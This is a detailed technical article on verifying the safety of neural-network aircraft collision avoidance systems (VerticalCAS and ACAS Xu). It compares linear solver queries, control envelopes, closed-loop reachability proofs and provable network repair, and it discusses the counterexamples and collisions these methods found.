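The network receives τ but not the closing speed, so its inputs don't determine how long the intruder will stay within 500 feet horizontally. Julian and colleagues assumed the worst case, a closing speed near zero, in which the intruder never leaves. Suppose the ownship is descending at 50 ft/s and receives an advisory to climb just as the intruder comes within 500 feet. At a closing speed of 500 ft/s, the intruder leaves that range after two seconds, during which the ownship sinks 84 feet. If the intruder might stay, the region has to allow for the 155 feet that the ownship sinks before it begins to rise. The difference shrinks when the intruder is farther away at the time of the advisory, because the ownship has often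 passed its lowest point before the intruder arrives.

The equation for the region's edge also contains the product v·τ, and both factors are inputs. Julian and colleagues divided the ownship's climb rates, from −100 to 100 ft/s, into 100 bands of 2 ft/s. Within each band, they drew the region for the least favourable rate. This fixes v, so v·τ becomes linear in τ and τ² is the only nonlinear term left.

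For that term they used tangents or chords, whichever made the unsafe region larger. Finally, they cut the region into thin slices, each between two values of τ and bounded by one straight line below and one above. Each slice is one query to Reluplex, which searches the slice for an input that makes the network recommend the advisory in question.

A query covers only states in which that advisory is unsafeable but another is safeable, so it can reveal an error by the network only where a better choice existed. The search therefore excludes any state in which every advisory looks unsafeable under the worst-case assumptions, even if one would have worked at the actual closing speed. The assumptions make the check of each advisory more cautious, but they also reduce the number of starting states that a proof would cover. In the ACAS X table, Jeannin and colleagues found 11 to 14 billion states,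 about 2% of the total, in which no advisory met the safeable condition.

### The counterexamples

Reluplex took 11 hours to answer 42,032 queries and found counterexamples in 3,957 of them. That is 9.4%, although Julian and colleagues report 9.14%. Under the assumptions above, the remaining slices contain no unsafeable advisory that the network could have avoided.

"Clear of conflict" accounts for 2,605 of the counterexamples, almost two thirds. In one, the intruder is close in time and altitude and a collision is imminent, but the network recommends doing nothing. Julian and colleagues suggest using such cases to correct both the network and the policy it was trained on.

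The total is the number of slices in which a counterexample was found, not the number of dangerous situations, because each query returns at most one example. The main run found 456 counterexamples for the network whose previous advisory is "clear of conflict". A second run on the same case found 1,476, most likely because it used smaller slices. A rate such as 9.4% is therefore a poor measure of how often the network would give bad advice in flight.

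### Why finer lines made no difference

The second run tested the linearization. Julian and colleagues used segments of 0.125, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 seconds, and for each length they drew the unsafe region once slightly too large and once slightly too small. The ten settings took 143,048 queries in all. The researchers report the same number of regions for each setting, although the query total does not divide evenly by ten. Each setting produced 1,476 counterexamples.

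Their explanation is that most counterexamples lie near the straight parts of the boundary, where a finer approximation changes nothing. The formula for the flight path supports this. For an ownship in level flight, the curve ends about three seconds after a normal climb advisory and about four seconds after the strongest one, while the counterexamples are densest around seven seconds. But the curve can last up to 15 seconds if the ownship is descending at full speed when it receives the climb advisory.

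A calculation not in the paper suggests a further reason. At an acceleration of g/4, the chord formula, M·Δ²/8, gives an error of 1 foot for a one-second segment and 4 feet for a two-second segment. The errors are a third larger at g/3. Even the coarsest lines therefore moved the edge by only a few percent of the NMAC cylinder's 100-foot half-height. The count would change only if all the violations in some slice lay within those few feet.

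The same flight-path formula gives the size of the other simplifications' effects. The table assumes level flight and an advisory to climb at 1,500 ft/min, except for the closing speed, which uses the descending aircraft from the earlier example.

| Simplification | Largest shift of the edge | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Straight segments of 1 second | 1 ft | Depends on the side chosen |
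| Straight segments of 2 seconds | 4 ft | Depends on the side chosen |
| Worst climb rate in a 2 ft/s band | 6 ft | False alarms |
| Worst closing speed | 71 ft | False alarms |
| Pilot reacts at once, not after 5 seconds | 125 ft | Missed hazards |

The last row covers pilot delay, which Julian and colleagues left for future work. According to Katz and colleagues, TCAS allows five seconds for the pilot to respond when it projects the effect of an advisory. A five-second delay leaves the climbing aircraft 125 feet lower than the model predicts, more than the half-height of the cylinder. Shortening the segments from two seconds to an eighth of a second recovers at most 4 feet.

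The test examined a network that makes many mistakes, some of them large, and a rough line is enough to find those. It therefore doesn't show how much accuracy a proof would need for a network that is nearly or entirely safe.

### Switching advisories at an exact point

Many counterexamples lay on the border between two advisories. When an intruder is ahead at roughly the ownship's altitude, the ownship should descend if the intruder is slightly higher and climb if it is slightly lower. Both manoeuvres are safeable while the intruder is far away, and neither is when it is very close. In between, the unsafeable regions for climbing and descending meet at a single point. Just above this point only a descent is safeable, and just below it only a climb.

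To avoid every counterexample, the network would have to switch from one advisory to the other exactly at that point. A network trained to approximate a table of scores will switch slightly too high or too low, and Reluplex finds counterexamples in the small region between. No third advisory is safeable near the point, so switching to another one would not remove them. Julian and colleagues call the requirement too strict and do not expect any network to satisfy it in all situations.

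In such a sliver the network violates the formula, so a more exact solver would report the same violation. It is less clear whether the network violates the requirement, because the calculation places the point there by assuming the slowest closing speed and the least favourable climb rate in the band, which an actual encounter would rarely combine. Most of these counterexamples are probably false alarms, but Julian and colleagues do not count how many of the 3,957 are of this kind.

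A proposed relaxed condition, *safeable2*, covers the states in which at least two advisories are safeable. The network could then change advisories within a small region rather than at a single point. The check would no longer include states with only one safeable advisory, which would eliminate many counterexamples.

Julian and colleagues report no results for safeable2, which would need a further argument to guarantee safety. The original guarantee works because an encounter that starts in a safeable state stays in one as long as the system keeps choosing safeable advisories. If the check omits a strip around the unsafe region, a proof must also show that no encounter enters the strip, or that the network behaves well there. Otherwise the relaxation replaces false alarms with missed hazards in the states where a wrong advisory matters most.

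### Keeping the curve in the query

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) checked networks of the same design while keeping the curved boundary. The check begins with a *control envelope*, a rule for which actions are permitted in each state. A single proof in KeYmaera X shows that any controller that obeys the rule avoids collisions for an unlimited time. The paper's method, VerSAILLE, then converts the rule into a query about the network.

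Their example of cruise control shows what such a query looks like. Let p be the distance to the car in front, v the rate at which that distance changes (negative when the gap is closing), and B the strongest braking. The car can still stop in time if

2B·p ≥ v²

The controller chooses an acceleration a every T seconds. Full braking is always permitted. Any other acceleration must leave enough room to brake at the next decision:

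2B·(p + v·T + ½·a·T²) > (v + a·T)²

A further condition rules out a collision in the time between decisions. The query is whether any p and v satisfy the first inequality but lead the network to output an a that breaks the rule. Expanding the last square gives the product of the input v and the output a, which a linear query cannot express exactly.

If no such values exist, the envelope's guarantee also applies to the network, however long the journey. This avoids a limitation of closed-loop verifiers, which follow the set of reachable states from one step to the next. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on automated drug delivery, points out that these verifiers' approximation errors accumulate, so they can give guarantees only for a limited time.

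Mosaic, the second part of the method, handles the curved query. It keeps each curved condition and adds a linear over-approximation and a linear under-approximation. It then divides the input space into non-overlapping tiles, each with its own linear query. Without this division, the conditions for one of the aircraft networks could combine in up to 39 trillion ways, but Mosaic needed only about 19,000 queries.

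nnenum, a solver for ReLU networks, takes the linear part of each query and returns every region that contains a violation. Within a region, each ReLU is either always on or always off, so Mosaic can replace the network with one linear function and use a solver for polynomial arithmetic to check whether any point in the region violates the original curved condition. If none does, Mosaic discards the region. The check has only as many unknowns as the network has inputs, however large the network is.

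The final answer therefore applies to the curved formula, although a linear solver did most of the computation. Splitting the problem this way is necessary. Six general-purpose solvers given the entire cruise-control problem failed to settle it within 12 hours, while Mosaic took 87 seconds.

The cruise-control experiments also show how many spurious regions Mosaic would report without the exact check. For a network with four layers of 64 neurons, it had to discard 1,889 with its coarsest approximation, 5,604 with the next finer one and 1,306 with the finest. Finer segments always improve the approximation of a single curve, but Mosaic also has steps that combine several pieces, and Teuber and colleagues suspect that these sometimes cancel the benefit.

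About 3% of the same network's inputs led to unsafe actions, some of which ended in simulated crashes. For comparison, Teuber and colleagues used NNV, a closed-loop tool, to try to prove that the car never leaves the set of states from which it can still brake in time. NNV accepts only linear constraints, so they had to approximate the edge of that set. An approximation that encloses the true set includes states from which a crash is unavoidable, so the proof fails for every controller. The alternative is to approximate from inside, which omits the states near the edge, where wrong decisions are most likely. With one choice of settings for the inner approximation, NNV "verified" the network for distances of 2 to 3, despite its known counterexamples.

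### Level flight: two networks safe, six unsafe

For the aircraft networks, Teuber and colleagues used the first envelope of Jeannin and colleagues and checked only intruders in level flight. They covered altitude differences of up to 8,000 feet, ownship climb rates of up to 100 ft/s in either direction, and times from 6 to 40 seconds. The last column of the table gives the number of counterexamples from 2019 for the network with the same previous advisory, excluding "clear of conflict" advisories.

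| Previous advisory | Result in 2024 | Counterexample regions | Hours | Counterexamples in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | none | 0.35 | 117 |
| Do not descend | Safe | none | 0.28 | 200 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 | 143 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 | 138 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 | Unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 | 129 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 | Unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 | 216 |
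| Strengthen descent to 2,500 | Unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 | 127 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 | Unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 | 185 |

In one of the unsafe cases, the network changes the ownship's advisory from a 1,500 ft/min climb to a descent. A near mid-air collision (NMAC) follows six seconds later.

The 2019 search found 317 counterexamples for the two networks that the 2024 study proved safe. The results do not necessarily conflict, because the studies checked different conditions. The envelope uses the older definition, under which an advisory must be safe if the pilot follows it forever. Its guarantee covers only encounters that start in a state where the current advisory is already safe by this definition, and the network may then keep that advisory or change to another safe one. If "do not climb" is no longer enough to avoid a collision and the network has to find an advisory that is, the guarantee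 does not cover that state, although the 2019 search included it whenever some advisory was safeable. The older definition also means that some of the 2024 regions may contain advisories that a later advisory could correct, which the designers of ACAS X had called false alarms.

For the "do not climb" network, the solver returned only spurious counterexamples when it used linear approximation alone. Only the exact check against the curved formula established that the network was safe. Teuber and colleagues conclude that the earlier linear check by Julian and colleagues is insufficient to prove safety.

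That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the experiment, because Teuber and colleagues used their own approximation, not the one from 2019, and do not report whether finer segments would have removed the spurious counterexamples. But their result does show, as the 2019 test could not, that a small error in the lines can be enough to prevent the proof when a network is safe by a narrow margin. The quality of the lines hardly affects how many mistakes a solver finds when those mistakes are large.

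The word "safe" in the table has two further limits. When Teuber and colleagues let the intruder climb or descend, a non-exhaustive search found counterexamples for both networks that are safe in level flight. They also excluded "clear of conflict" advisories, as Jeannin and colleagues had done in their first model. That advisory sets no limit on the climb rate, so it has no flight path from which to draw a safe region. It also accounted for two thirds of the counterexamples in 2019. The 2024 results would therefore not show cases where the network issues this advisory when it should warn the pilot.

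A second theorem by Jeannin and colleagues already provides an envelope that includes "clear of conflict". It allows the system to issue no advisory as long as some advisory would still be safe after both the system's and the pilot's delays. It also drops the assumption that pilots react at once, which was the largest error among the 2019 simplifications. Checking the networks against this envelope would address both problems, but it would also make the query more complicated.

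### Work since 2025

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) also applies the envelope method to straight-line highway driving, with reaction times and braking power that may vary within limits. A proved envelope can provide a query about the network or act as a monitor that overrides unsafe actions while the car is driving. The monitor needs no linearization because it only evaluates the curved formula for one state at a time.

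For VerticalCAS itself, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, replace the geometric requirement with the requirement that the system give the same advisory as the original lookup table at every grid point. They run the network on the whole grid and store each input for which its output differs from the table's, together with the table's advisory. In flight, the system searches this list first and uses the network only if the current input is not there. In the best designs, the network matches at least 97% of the table, and the network and list together take up less than a tenth of the table's memory.

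This approach needs no flight paths, tangents or worst-case closing speeds, and it makes no errors relative to the table at the grid points. But aircraft also fly between grid points, so an earlier version of the technique, for the horizontal system, checked whole boxes of inputs. The requirement also assumes the table is correct. Jeannin and colleagues found up to 899 million states in the ACAS X table where the recommended advisory was not safeable but another was. They tested a different and larger table than the one for VerticalCAS, but a system that perfectly reproduces the VerticalCAS table would also reproduce any such error in it.

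## ACAS Xu: checking single decisions when the requirement concerns a whole encounter

The queries about the vertical system came from flight paths, so each one reflected what would happen after the advisory, but the standard queries about ACAS Xu, the horizontal system, do not reflect this. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced the solver of that name and tested it on ten properties of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Each property specifies how a network's five scores must compare in a given set of situations. The requirement, that there is no near mid-air collision (NMAC), covers a minute or more of flight.

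### The ten properties

In the formulas below, ρ is the distance to the intruder in feet, θ is the bearing of the intruder from the ownship's nose (in radians, positive to the left), ψ is the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's, and v and w are the speeds of the ownship and the intruder in feet per second. τ is the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and it helps select the network. The lowest score is best.

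Property 3 reads in full:

When 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v ≥ 980, and w ≥ 960, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.

The intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the ownship, so the network must advise some turn. The solver searches this box for an input where the score of "clear of conflict" is less than or equal to each of the other four scores. Reluplex proved the property for all 42 networks it covers, which exclude the three where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and τ is 60 seconds or more.

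Property 2 is about a distant, slow intruder:

ρ ≥ 55,947.691,  v ≥ 1,145,  w ≤ 60
Required: "clear of conflict" does not have the highest score.

Property 2 covers the 36 networks whose previous advisory was a turn, and Reluplex found violations in 35 of them. Katz and colleagues later judged these violations acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so after a turn they may still prefer turning when the intruder is far away. If they are right, property 2 raises a false alarm for nearly every network that fails it.

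The other properties have the same form:

| Property | Networks | Situation | Required | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | Same as property 2 | "Clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | Holds for 41, no answer for 4 |
| 2 | 36 | Distant, slow intruder | "Clear of conflict" is not the worst | Violated by 35, holds for 1 |
| 3 | 42 | Intruder close ahead, head-on | "Clear of conflict" is not the best | Holds for all |
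| 4 | 42 | Intruder close ahead, same direction, slower | "Clear of conflict" is not the best | Holds for all |
| 5 | 1 | Intruder 250–400 ft away, ahead to the left | "Strong right" is the best | Holds |
| 6 | 1 | Intruder beyond 12,000 ft, at least 40° off the nose | "Clear of conflict" is the best | Holds |
| 7 | 1 | Any position, τ = 100 s | Neither strong turn is the best | No answer |
| 8 | 1 | Intruder behind to the right, τ = 100 s, after "weak left" | "Weak left" or "clear of conflict" is the best | Violated |
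| 9 | 1 | Slow intruder 2,000–7,000 ft away, ahead to the right, after "weak right" | "Strong left" is the best | Holds |
| 10 | 1 | Fast intruder beyond 36,000 ft, after "strong left" | "Clear of conflict" is the best | Holds |

The violation of property 8 was a real fault because the network disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to reproduce. Katz and colleagues planned to retrain the network. Property 8 has since become a common test case for methods that repair neural networks.

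Even formulas this short change as people copy them. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) counts 34 networks that violate property 2, not 35. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) describes the property as forbidding the network to choose "clear of conflict", and treats an output as unsafe when that advisory has the lowest score. This reverses the meaning, because "clear of conflict" is good advice when the intruder is distant and slow. A solver can check either version, since both are linear.

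The competition's version of the benchmark also differs from the original because Ladner and colleagues run properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, adding 15 queries that the 2017 study left out. Reluplex reported 36 violations and left five queries unanswered, while the 2026 competition reports 47 failures. If both sets of answers are right, at least six of the failures come from the added queries. Six of the 15 test whether a network responds to an intruder close ahead when vertical separation will last at least another minute, and "clear of conflict" may well be the correct advice in that situation.

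### What the properties imply about collisions

None of the ten properties mentions a later moment or a distance the aircraft must keep. Six of them (1, 2, 6, 7, 8 and 10) mainly limit unnecessary or inconsistent advice. Properties 1 and 2 do not determine which advisory the network issues, since "clear of conflict" can score below 1,500, or not be the worst-scoring advisory, while a strong turn scores better and is issued instead.

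Property 3 has almost no bearing on collisions, although it looks the most like a safety requirement. The aircraft approach each other at 1,939 ft/s or more, so from 1,800 feet they meet within 0.93 seconds. In that time, a strong turn of 3 degrees per second moves the ownship about 20 feet sideways. Even with the largest sideways offset that the box allows, the aircraft pass within 170 feet of each other whatever the network advises. An NMAC is certain if they are at the same altitude. If they lose vertical separation only after five seconds, they have already passed each other and no turn was needed.

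Property 5 covers an even later point in the encounter. It applies to the network for τ = 0, when vertical separation is already lost, and the intruder is 250 to 400 feet away, so every input in the box is already an NMAC. In properties 4 and 9, a turn can still prevent an NMAC in at least part of each box, but the properties constrain only the first advisory.

Katz and colleagues wrote the properties to evaluate a solver and did not present them as a proof of collision avoidance. They suggested combining their technique with the safe regions of Jeannin and colleagues to show that following the advisories avoids collisions. In a companion paper, *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), they said they considered only properties expressible as linear constraints on a network's inputs and outputs, and that many properties of interest seemed to be of this kind.

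### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked the networks together with the motion of the aircraft. Their assumptions favour the system. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the ownship keeps its speed and follows each advisory instantly and exactly, and the sensors are perfect. "Clear of conflict" means that the ownship flies straight on, although a real pilot would be free to turn. A failure under these assumptions cannot be blamed on sensor error, a slow pilot response or an unexpected manoeuvre by the intruder.

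Their method rounds the aircraft's positions, headings and speeds to a grid before running a network. The network then has finitely many possible inputs, so the verifier can run it on each one instead of reasoning about its neurons. The method works backward from collisions, dividing all NMAC states into small cells and computing where the aircraft were one second earlier. For a fixed turn rate, this step is exactly linear in the positions and velocities, so it needs only a matrix multiplication. The method then runs the networks on the earlier states to find those in which the system would have issued the advisory that led to the cell. It repeats this until no earlier states remain, which means the cell is unreachable, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is outside the networks' range and therefore a possible start of an encounter.

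The first attempt used steps of 500 feet, 100 ft/s and 1.5 degrees, which gave 1,267,200 cells. It usually found a collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran then replayed the starting positions with the original networks and no rounding, and the aircraft still came within 500 feet of each other. The collisions are therefore failures of the networks under the stated assumptions, not of the approximation.

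In one of them, the ownship flies at 140 ft/s and the intruder at 1,113 ft/s. The system advises a turn almost as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the aircraft still pass 309 feet apart. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this case.

Another encounter is harder to excuse. The intruder approaches from behind and to the left at 1,100 ft/s, while the ownship flies at 114 ft/s and has already cleared the intruder's path. Based on the starting positions and speeds, the aircraft would pass about 4,300 feet apart if the ownship flew straight. Seven seconds into the encounter, with the intruder still 54,500 feet away, the system advises a weak right turn. It repeats that advice for 47 seconds and then mostly advises a strong right turn. The ownship turns almost 90 degrees, back into the intruder's path, and the distance between them falls to 254 feet.

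No moment of this encounter lies inside the input box of any of the ten properties, because the speeds, the headings or the network in use always differ. A network could therefore satisfy all ten and still cause the collision, even though no single advisory in the sequence looks obviously wrong. A gentle turn away from a fast aircraft ten miles behind, for example, is a plausible recommendation that becomes dangerous because of what happens over the next minute.

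Bak and Tran point out that the usual measure of these systems can also hide such cases. It compares the number of NMACs in many simulated encounters with and without the system, so a system that causes some NMACs still does well if it prevents far more.

### Where the proof succeeded

Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried again with the ownship restricted to 1,000–1,200 ft/s. With steps of 250 feet, 50 ft/s and 1.5 degrees, they checked 3.7 million cells in about 32 minutes and proved the rounded system safe.

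This proof has two limits beyond its ideal assumptions. It covers the system with rounded inputs, so it would apply to an aircraft only if the aircraft also rounded its inputs. Bak and Tran see such rounding as a possible route to certification, since it makes any network behave like a large table. The proof also checks the distance only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,400 ft/s cross the 1,000-foot width of the collision cylinder in 0.4 seconds, so an NMAC could begin and end between two checks. Standard methods can cover the time between checks by enlarging the sets of states, but the published proof does not use them.

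The system fails just below that speed range. Between 950 and 1,000 ft/s, Bak and Tran refined the grid until they found a collision under the original networks, with the ownship at 964.1 ft/s and the intruder at 1,198 ft/s. The aircraft lose vertical separation after 75 seconds, when they are 498.5 feet apart, 1.5 feet inside the limit. If the 500-foot circle were replaced with an inscribed polygon, even one with 32 sides could count this position as clear. An inscribed square would have been enough to detect the tail-chase collision, where the aircraft were 254 feet apart.

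Random simulation rarely finds such cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters at the same altitude, with starting conditions spread evenly over the operating range, and found an average of 17.07 collisions per batch. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07. In the same-altitude collisions, the ownship flew at 133 ft/s on average and the intruder at 998 ft/s, though one sentence in the paper reverses the two speeds. The fastest ownship in any of these collisions flew at 452 ft/s, while the backward search found a same-altitude collision with the ownship flying at 882 ft/s. The rates do not predict how often collisions would happen in real traffic, where such extreme differences in speed are presumably less common.

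The networks compress the lookup table of an early ACAS Xu prototype, and the results do not extend to the system as later standardised. Bak and Tran tested the networks but not the table, so the collisions may come from the table, the compression or both. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) replaces the networks with graphs of yes-or-no tests. This removes the need for a neural network verifier but leaves open what a whole sequence of advisories does.

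### Similar systems that are safe in closed loop

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, had already called the ten properties "only sanity checks". They proved closed-loop safety for VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS networks.

The method works forwards in time. It divides the input space into cells and uses a verifier, ReluVal, to find every advisory that the network could issue somewhere in each cell. It then assumes that any of these advisories could be issued anywhere in the cell, and computes which cells the aircraft could reach one second later. The calculation stops when the reachable set includes a near mid-air collision (NMAC) or no longer changes. If the set stops changing without including an NMAC, the system is safe for all future time. The reachable set is an over-approximation, so an NMAC in it may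 be spurious.

For VerticalCAS with an intruder in level flight, the proof held when the pilot's acceleration differed from the nominal value by up to 5 ft/s². The guaranteed vertical separation at τ = 0 fell from 390 feet to 101 feet as that tolerance grew, and at 6 ft/s² the proof failed. A three-second pilot delay also made the proof fail, because the network kept reversing its advice while the pilot followed older instructions. Prohibiting a second reversal restored the guarantee.

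These networks are smaller than the VerticalCAS networks in which Reluplex had found thousands of unsafeable advisories, so the two results do not directly conflict. Still, they are consistent with the suspicion that many of those counterexamples were false alarms. Unlike the earlier check, the closed-loop check accounts for whether an encounter ever reaches the state in question and what the system does next.

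The horizontal proof was more fragile. It guaranteed a separation of 1,046 feet when the ownship flew at 200 ft/s, the intruder flew at 185 ft/s, and both held their nominal turn rates exactly. The proof failed when the turn rates were allowed to vary slightly. Julian and Kochenderfer then retrained the networks to alert earlier and more often, and proved the new ones safe with a turn-rate tolerance of 0.2 degrees per second. They could not prove safety when the aircraft flew at equal speeds or when the measured position had a 5% error.

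The horizontal result and Bak and Tran's collisions don't contradict each other, because they cover different speeds. When Bak and Tran fixed the speeds at 200 and 185 ft/s, their method proved the rounded version of the larger ACAS Xu networks safe in 60.6 seconds. Most of the collisions they found by simulation had an intruder several times faster than the ownship. Whether the system is safe in closed loop therefore depends heavily on the range of speeds considered.

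### Closed-loop benchmarks

In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues wrote ten closed-loop properties to complement the original ones. Each describes an encounter, such as an intruder flying at 900 ft/s directly behind an ownship flying at 463 ft/s, and requires that no near mid-air collision (NMAC) follow. The ownship's starting position may vary by 5,000 feet in one direction and 200 feet in the other. The benchmark covers the five networks for aircraft at the same altitude, and the system issues advice every two seconds rather than every second.

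Two tools, NNV and nnenum, verified all ten cases as safe. On average, nnenum took 172 seconds per case and NNV about 39 hours. One reason is that nnenum replaces the curved relation between the aircraft's positions and the network's inputs with a local linear one, which it estimates from simulations. The description of this step gives no bound on its error. NNV encloses the nonlinear motion, so its results are the stronger evidence. In simulations of the example above, the two tools' ownship positions differed by up to about 1,100 feet because their advisories differed at one step.

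The ten safe results are also consistent with the collisions. The intruder is at most three times as fast as the ownship in all ten cases, but almost ten times as fast in the tail chase that ends in a collision. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues state that the cases are not meant to cover the whole state space.

Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, proposed eight benchmarks of increasing difficulty. The first varies only the starting distance, and the last varies the distance, both speeds and the intruder's heading. They believed that the last was out of reach for the verification tools of the time. Their simulations of it also show what the assumption of a straight-flying intruder hides. About 8 in a million encounters at the same altitude ended in a collision when the intruder flew straight, and between 411 and 599 in a million when it held a constant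 turn. (The tables label these figures both as percentages and as counts per million, but only the percentages are consistent with Bak and Tran's rate.)

*Closing the Loop* (2026) applies branch-and-bound, the splitting technique behind the best single-decision verifiers, to networks that control a physical system. Its test problems include a car that must keep its distance from a braking car ahead. The method follows the system for a fixed number of time steps and, on its benchmarks, assumes that each rate of change stays constant within a step. A proof therefore covers only this stepped approximation of the motion, and only for a limited time.

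### How much of the loss comes from linearity

Linearization loses nothing for the ten original properties, because their input sets are boxes and the comparisons between scores are already linear. The collision cylinder has a curved wall, but the networks take distance as an input, so "within 500 feet" is the linear constraint ρ ≤ 500. Property 6 leaves a gap in the range of bearings, but two boxes describe its input set exactly.

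The closed-loop check does need flat faces, but they add little error. A small range of speeds and headings forms a slightly curved patch of possible velocities, which Bak and Tran enclose in a five-sided polygon. For a range of 1.5 degrees and a top speed of 1,200 ft/s, the polygon extends about 0.1 ft/s beyond the patch, or roughly 6 feet over a minute of straight flight. Because the polygon contains the whole patch, this error can cause a false alarm but can't hide a collision. In the tail chase, by contrast, a series of decisions reduces a miss of 4,300 feet to one of 254 feet, and the single-decision properties don't cover that series.

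Almost all of the loss therefore comes from leaving out time. Linearity contributed indirectly by influencing which properties people wrote down, because a solver in 2017 could check a comparison of scores over a box of inputs but not a statement about the next minute of flight.

A proved control envelope, like the one Teuber and colleagues used for vertical avoidance, would let a query about one decision account for later moments in the encounter, but the query would need a nonlinear formula. That formula would probably be harder to handle for horizontal avoidance, because the position of a turning aircraft relative to a moving intruder involves sines and cosines of the turn angle, and Mosaic accepts only polynomial arithmetic.

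## Repairing a network to satisfy linear constraints

When a query finds a real fault, such as a violation of property 8 by one of the ACAS Xu networks, someone has to change the network. Retraining on the faulty cases often helps, but it does not guarantee that the fault is gone or that no new ones have appeared. Provable repair methods instead use a solver to choose new weights, with the property as a constraint. These methods accept a narrower range of constraints than verifiers do, so translating a requirement for repair may lose more of it than translating it for verification.

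### Why unknown weights are harder than unknown inputs

The linear treatment of ReLU networks relies on fixed weights, because an unknown weight times an unknown input is not linear. Even when the input is known, a repair method must deal with weights in consecutive layers multiplying each other, and with weight changes that can switch neurons on or off.

A small example from Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, illustrates the switching. For positive inputs, their network computes

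y = −max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1)

so y falls from 0 to −1 as x rises to 1, then stays at −1. Suppose the weight on x in the second neuron changes from 1 to w. At x = 0.8 that neuron outputs max(0, 0.8w − 1), which is 0 until w reaches 1.25 and then rises. Even at a single input, the output is not a linear function of the weight. In a real network, the solver would have to consider every on-off pattern that the new weights might cause. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that an earlier solver-based method repaired only three points of an ACAS Xu network after running for a few days.

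Changing only the last layer avoids the problem, because no later weights or ReLUs follow it. For the other layers, Sotoudeh and Thakur use two copies of the network. One copy keeps the old weights and determines which neurons are on. The other has the new weights and computes the output, using the on-off pattern from the first copy. They call this a decoupled network. In the example, let a be the change to the first neuron's weight, b the change to the second neuron's weight, and c the change to its constant term. The new output is

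y = −(1 + a)·x  for x between 0 and 1
y = −(1 + a)·x + (1 + b)·x − 1 + c  for x above 1

For any given x, this is linear in a, b and c. It stays linear only if the changes are all in one layer, because changes in two layers would multiply each other.

The disadvantage is that neighbouring pieces of the function no longer have to meet. In one of the paper's examples, a repair at the points 0.5 and 1.5 sets a to 0.6 and b to about 1.13. The output then jumps from −1.6 to about −0.47 at x = 1, where the original network was continuous. In a controller, such a jump could turn a tiny difference in a sensor reading into a large difference in the action.

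### From a region to a list of points

Now suppose the example network must output a value between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The original network fails for every x above 0.8. The region overlaps two linear pieces, which meet at x = 1. On each piece y is linear in x, so it stays within the limits everywhere if it does so at both ends. Infinitely many conditions therefore reduce to four:

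x = 0.5:  −0.8 ≤ −0.5 − 0.5a ≤ −0.4
x = 1, from the left:  −0.8 ≤ −1 − a ≤ −0.4
x = 1, from the right:  −0.8 ≤ −1 − a + b + c ≤ −0.4
x = 1.5:  −0.8 ≤ −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b + c ≤ −0.4

The first line requires a ≥ −0.2 and the second a ≤ −0.2, so a must be −0.2. With b and c left at 0, the other two lines also hold.

The general method cuts the input polytope along the boundaries of the network's linear pieces and lists the corners of every part. A linear program then finds the smallest change to the chosen layer's value weights that puts the output at every corner in the permitted polytope. The list of corners remains valid after the repair because the decoupled network keeps the original linear pieces. If the linear program has no solution, no change to those weights can satisfy the constraints.

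Nothing is lost up to this point, provided the inputs and the permitted outputs each form a polytope. The difficulty is the number of pieces. Sotoudeh and Thakur cite theoretical results suggesting that a network with m neurons has on the order of mⁿ pieces on an n-dimensional region. For an ACAS Xu network, which has 300 neurons, that is about 90,000 pieces in two dimensions and more than two trillion in five.

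### The ACAS Xu repair

Property 8 requires the network to output "weak left" or "clear of conflict" throughout a five-dimensional box of situations. The method could not handle the box because, for networks of this size, the available algorithm could find the linear pieces only in one or two dimensions. It also could not handle the "or", which makes the set of permitted outputs a union of two polytopes that a linear program cannot express.

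Sotoudeh and Thakur replaced the box with ten randomly chosen two-dimensional slices that contained violations. At each corner on those slices, they required whichever of the two advisories had the better score in the faulty network. Solving the linear program then gave a repair of the last layer, and the whole process took 21.2 seconds.

In a test on 5,466 violations from twelve other slices, none of them in the repair set, the repaired network corrected 5,176 (94.69%). A second test sampled 5,466 points that the original network had classified correctly, and the repaired network still classified all of them correctly.

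The two simplifications err in opposite directions. Requiring one advisory strengthens the property, so a network that meets the stronger version also meets the original. But the stronger version may have no repair, and the linear program had no solution for any layer except the last. Another choice of advisories might have made those layers repairable.

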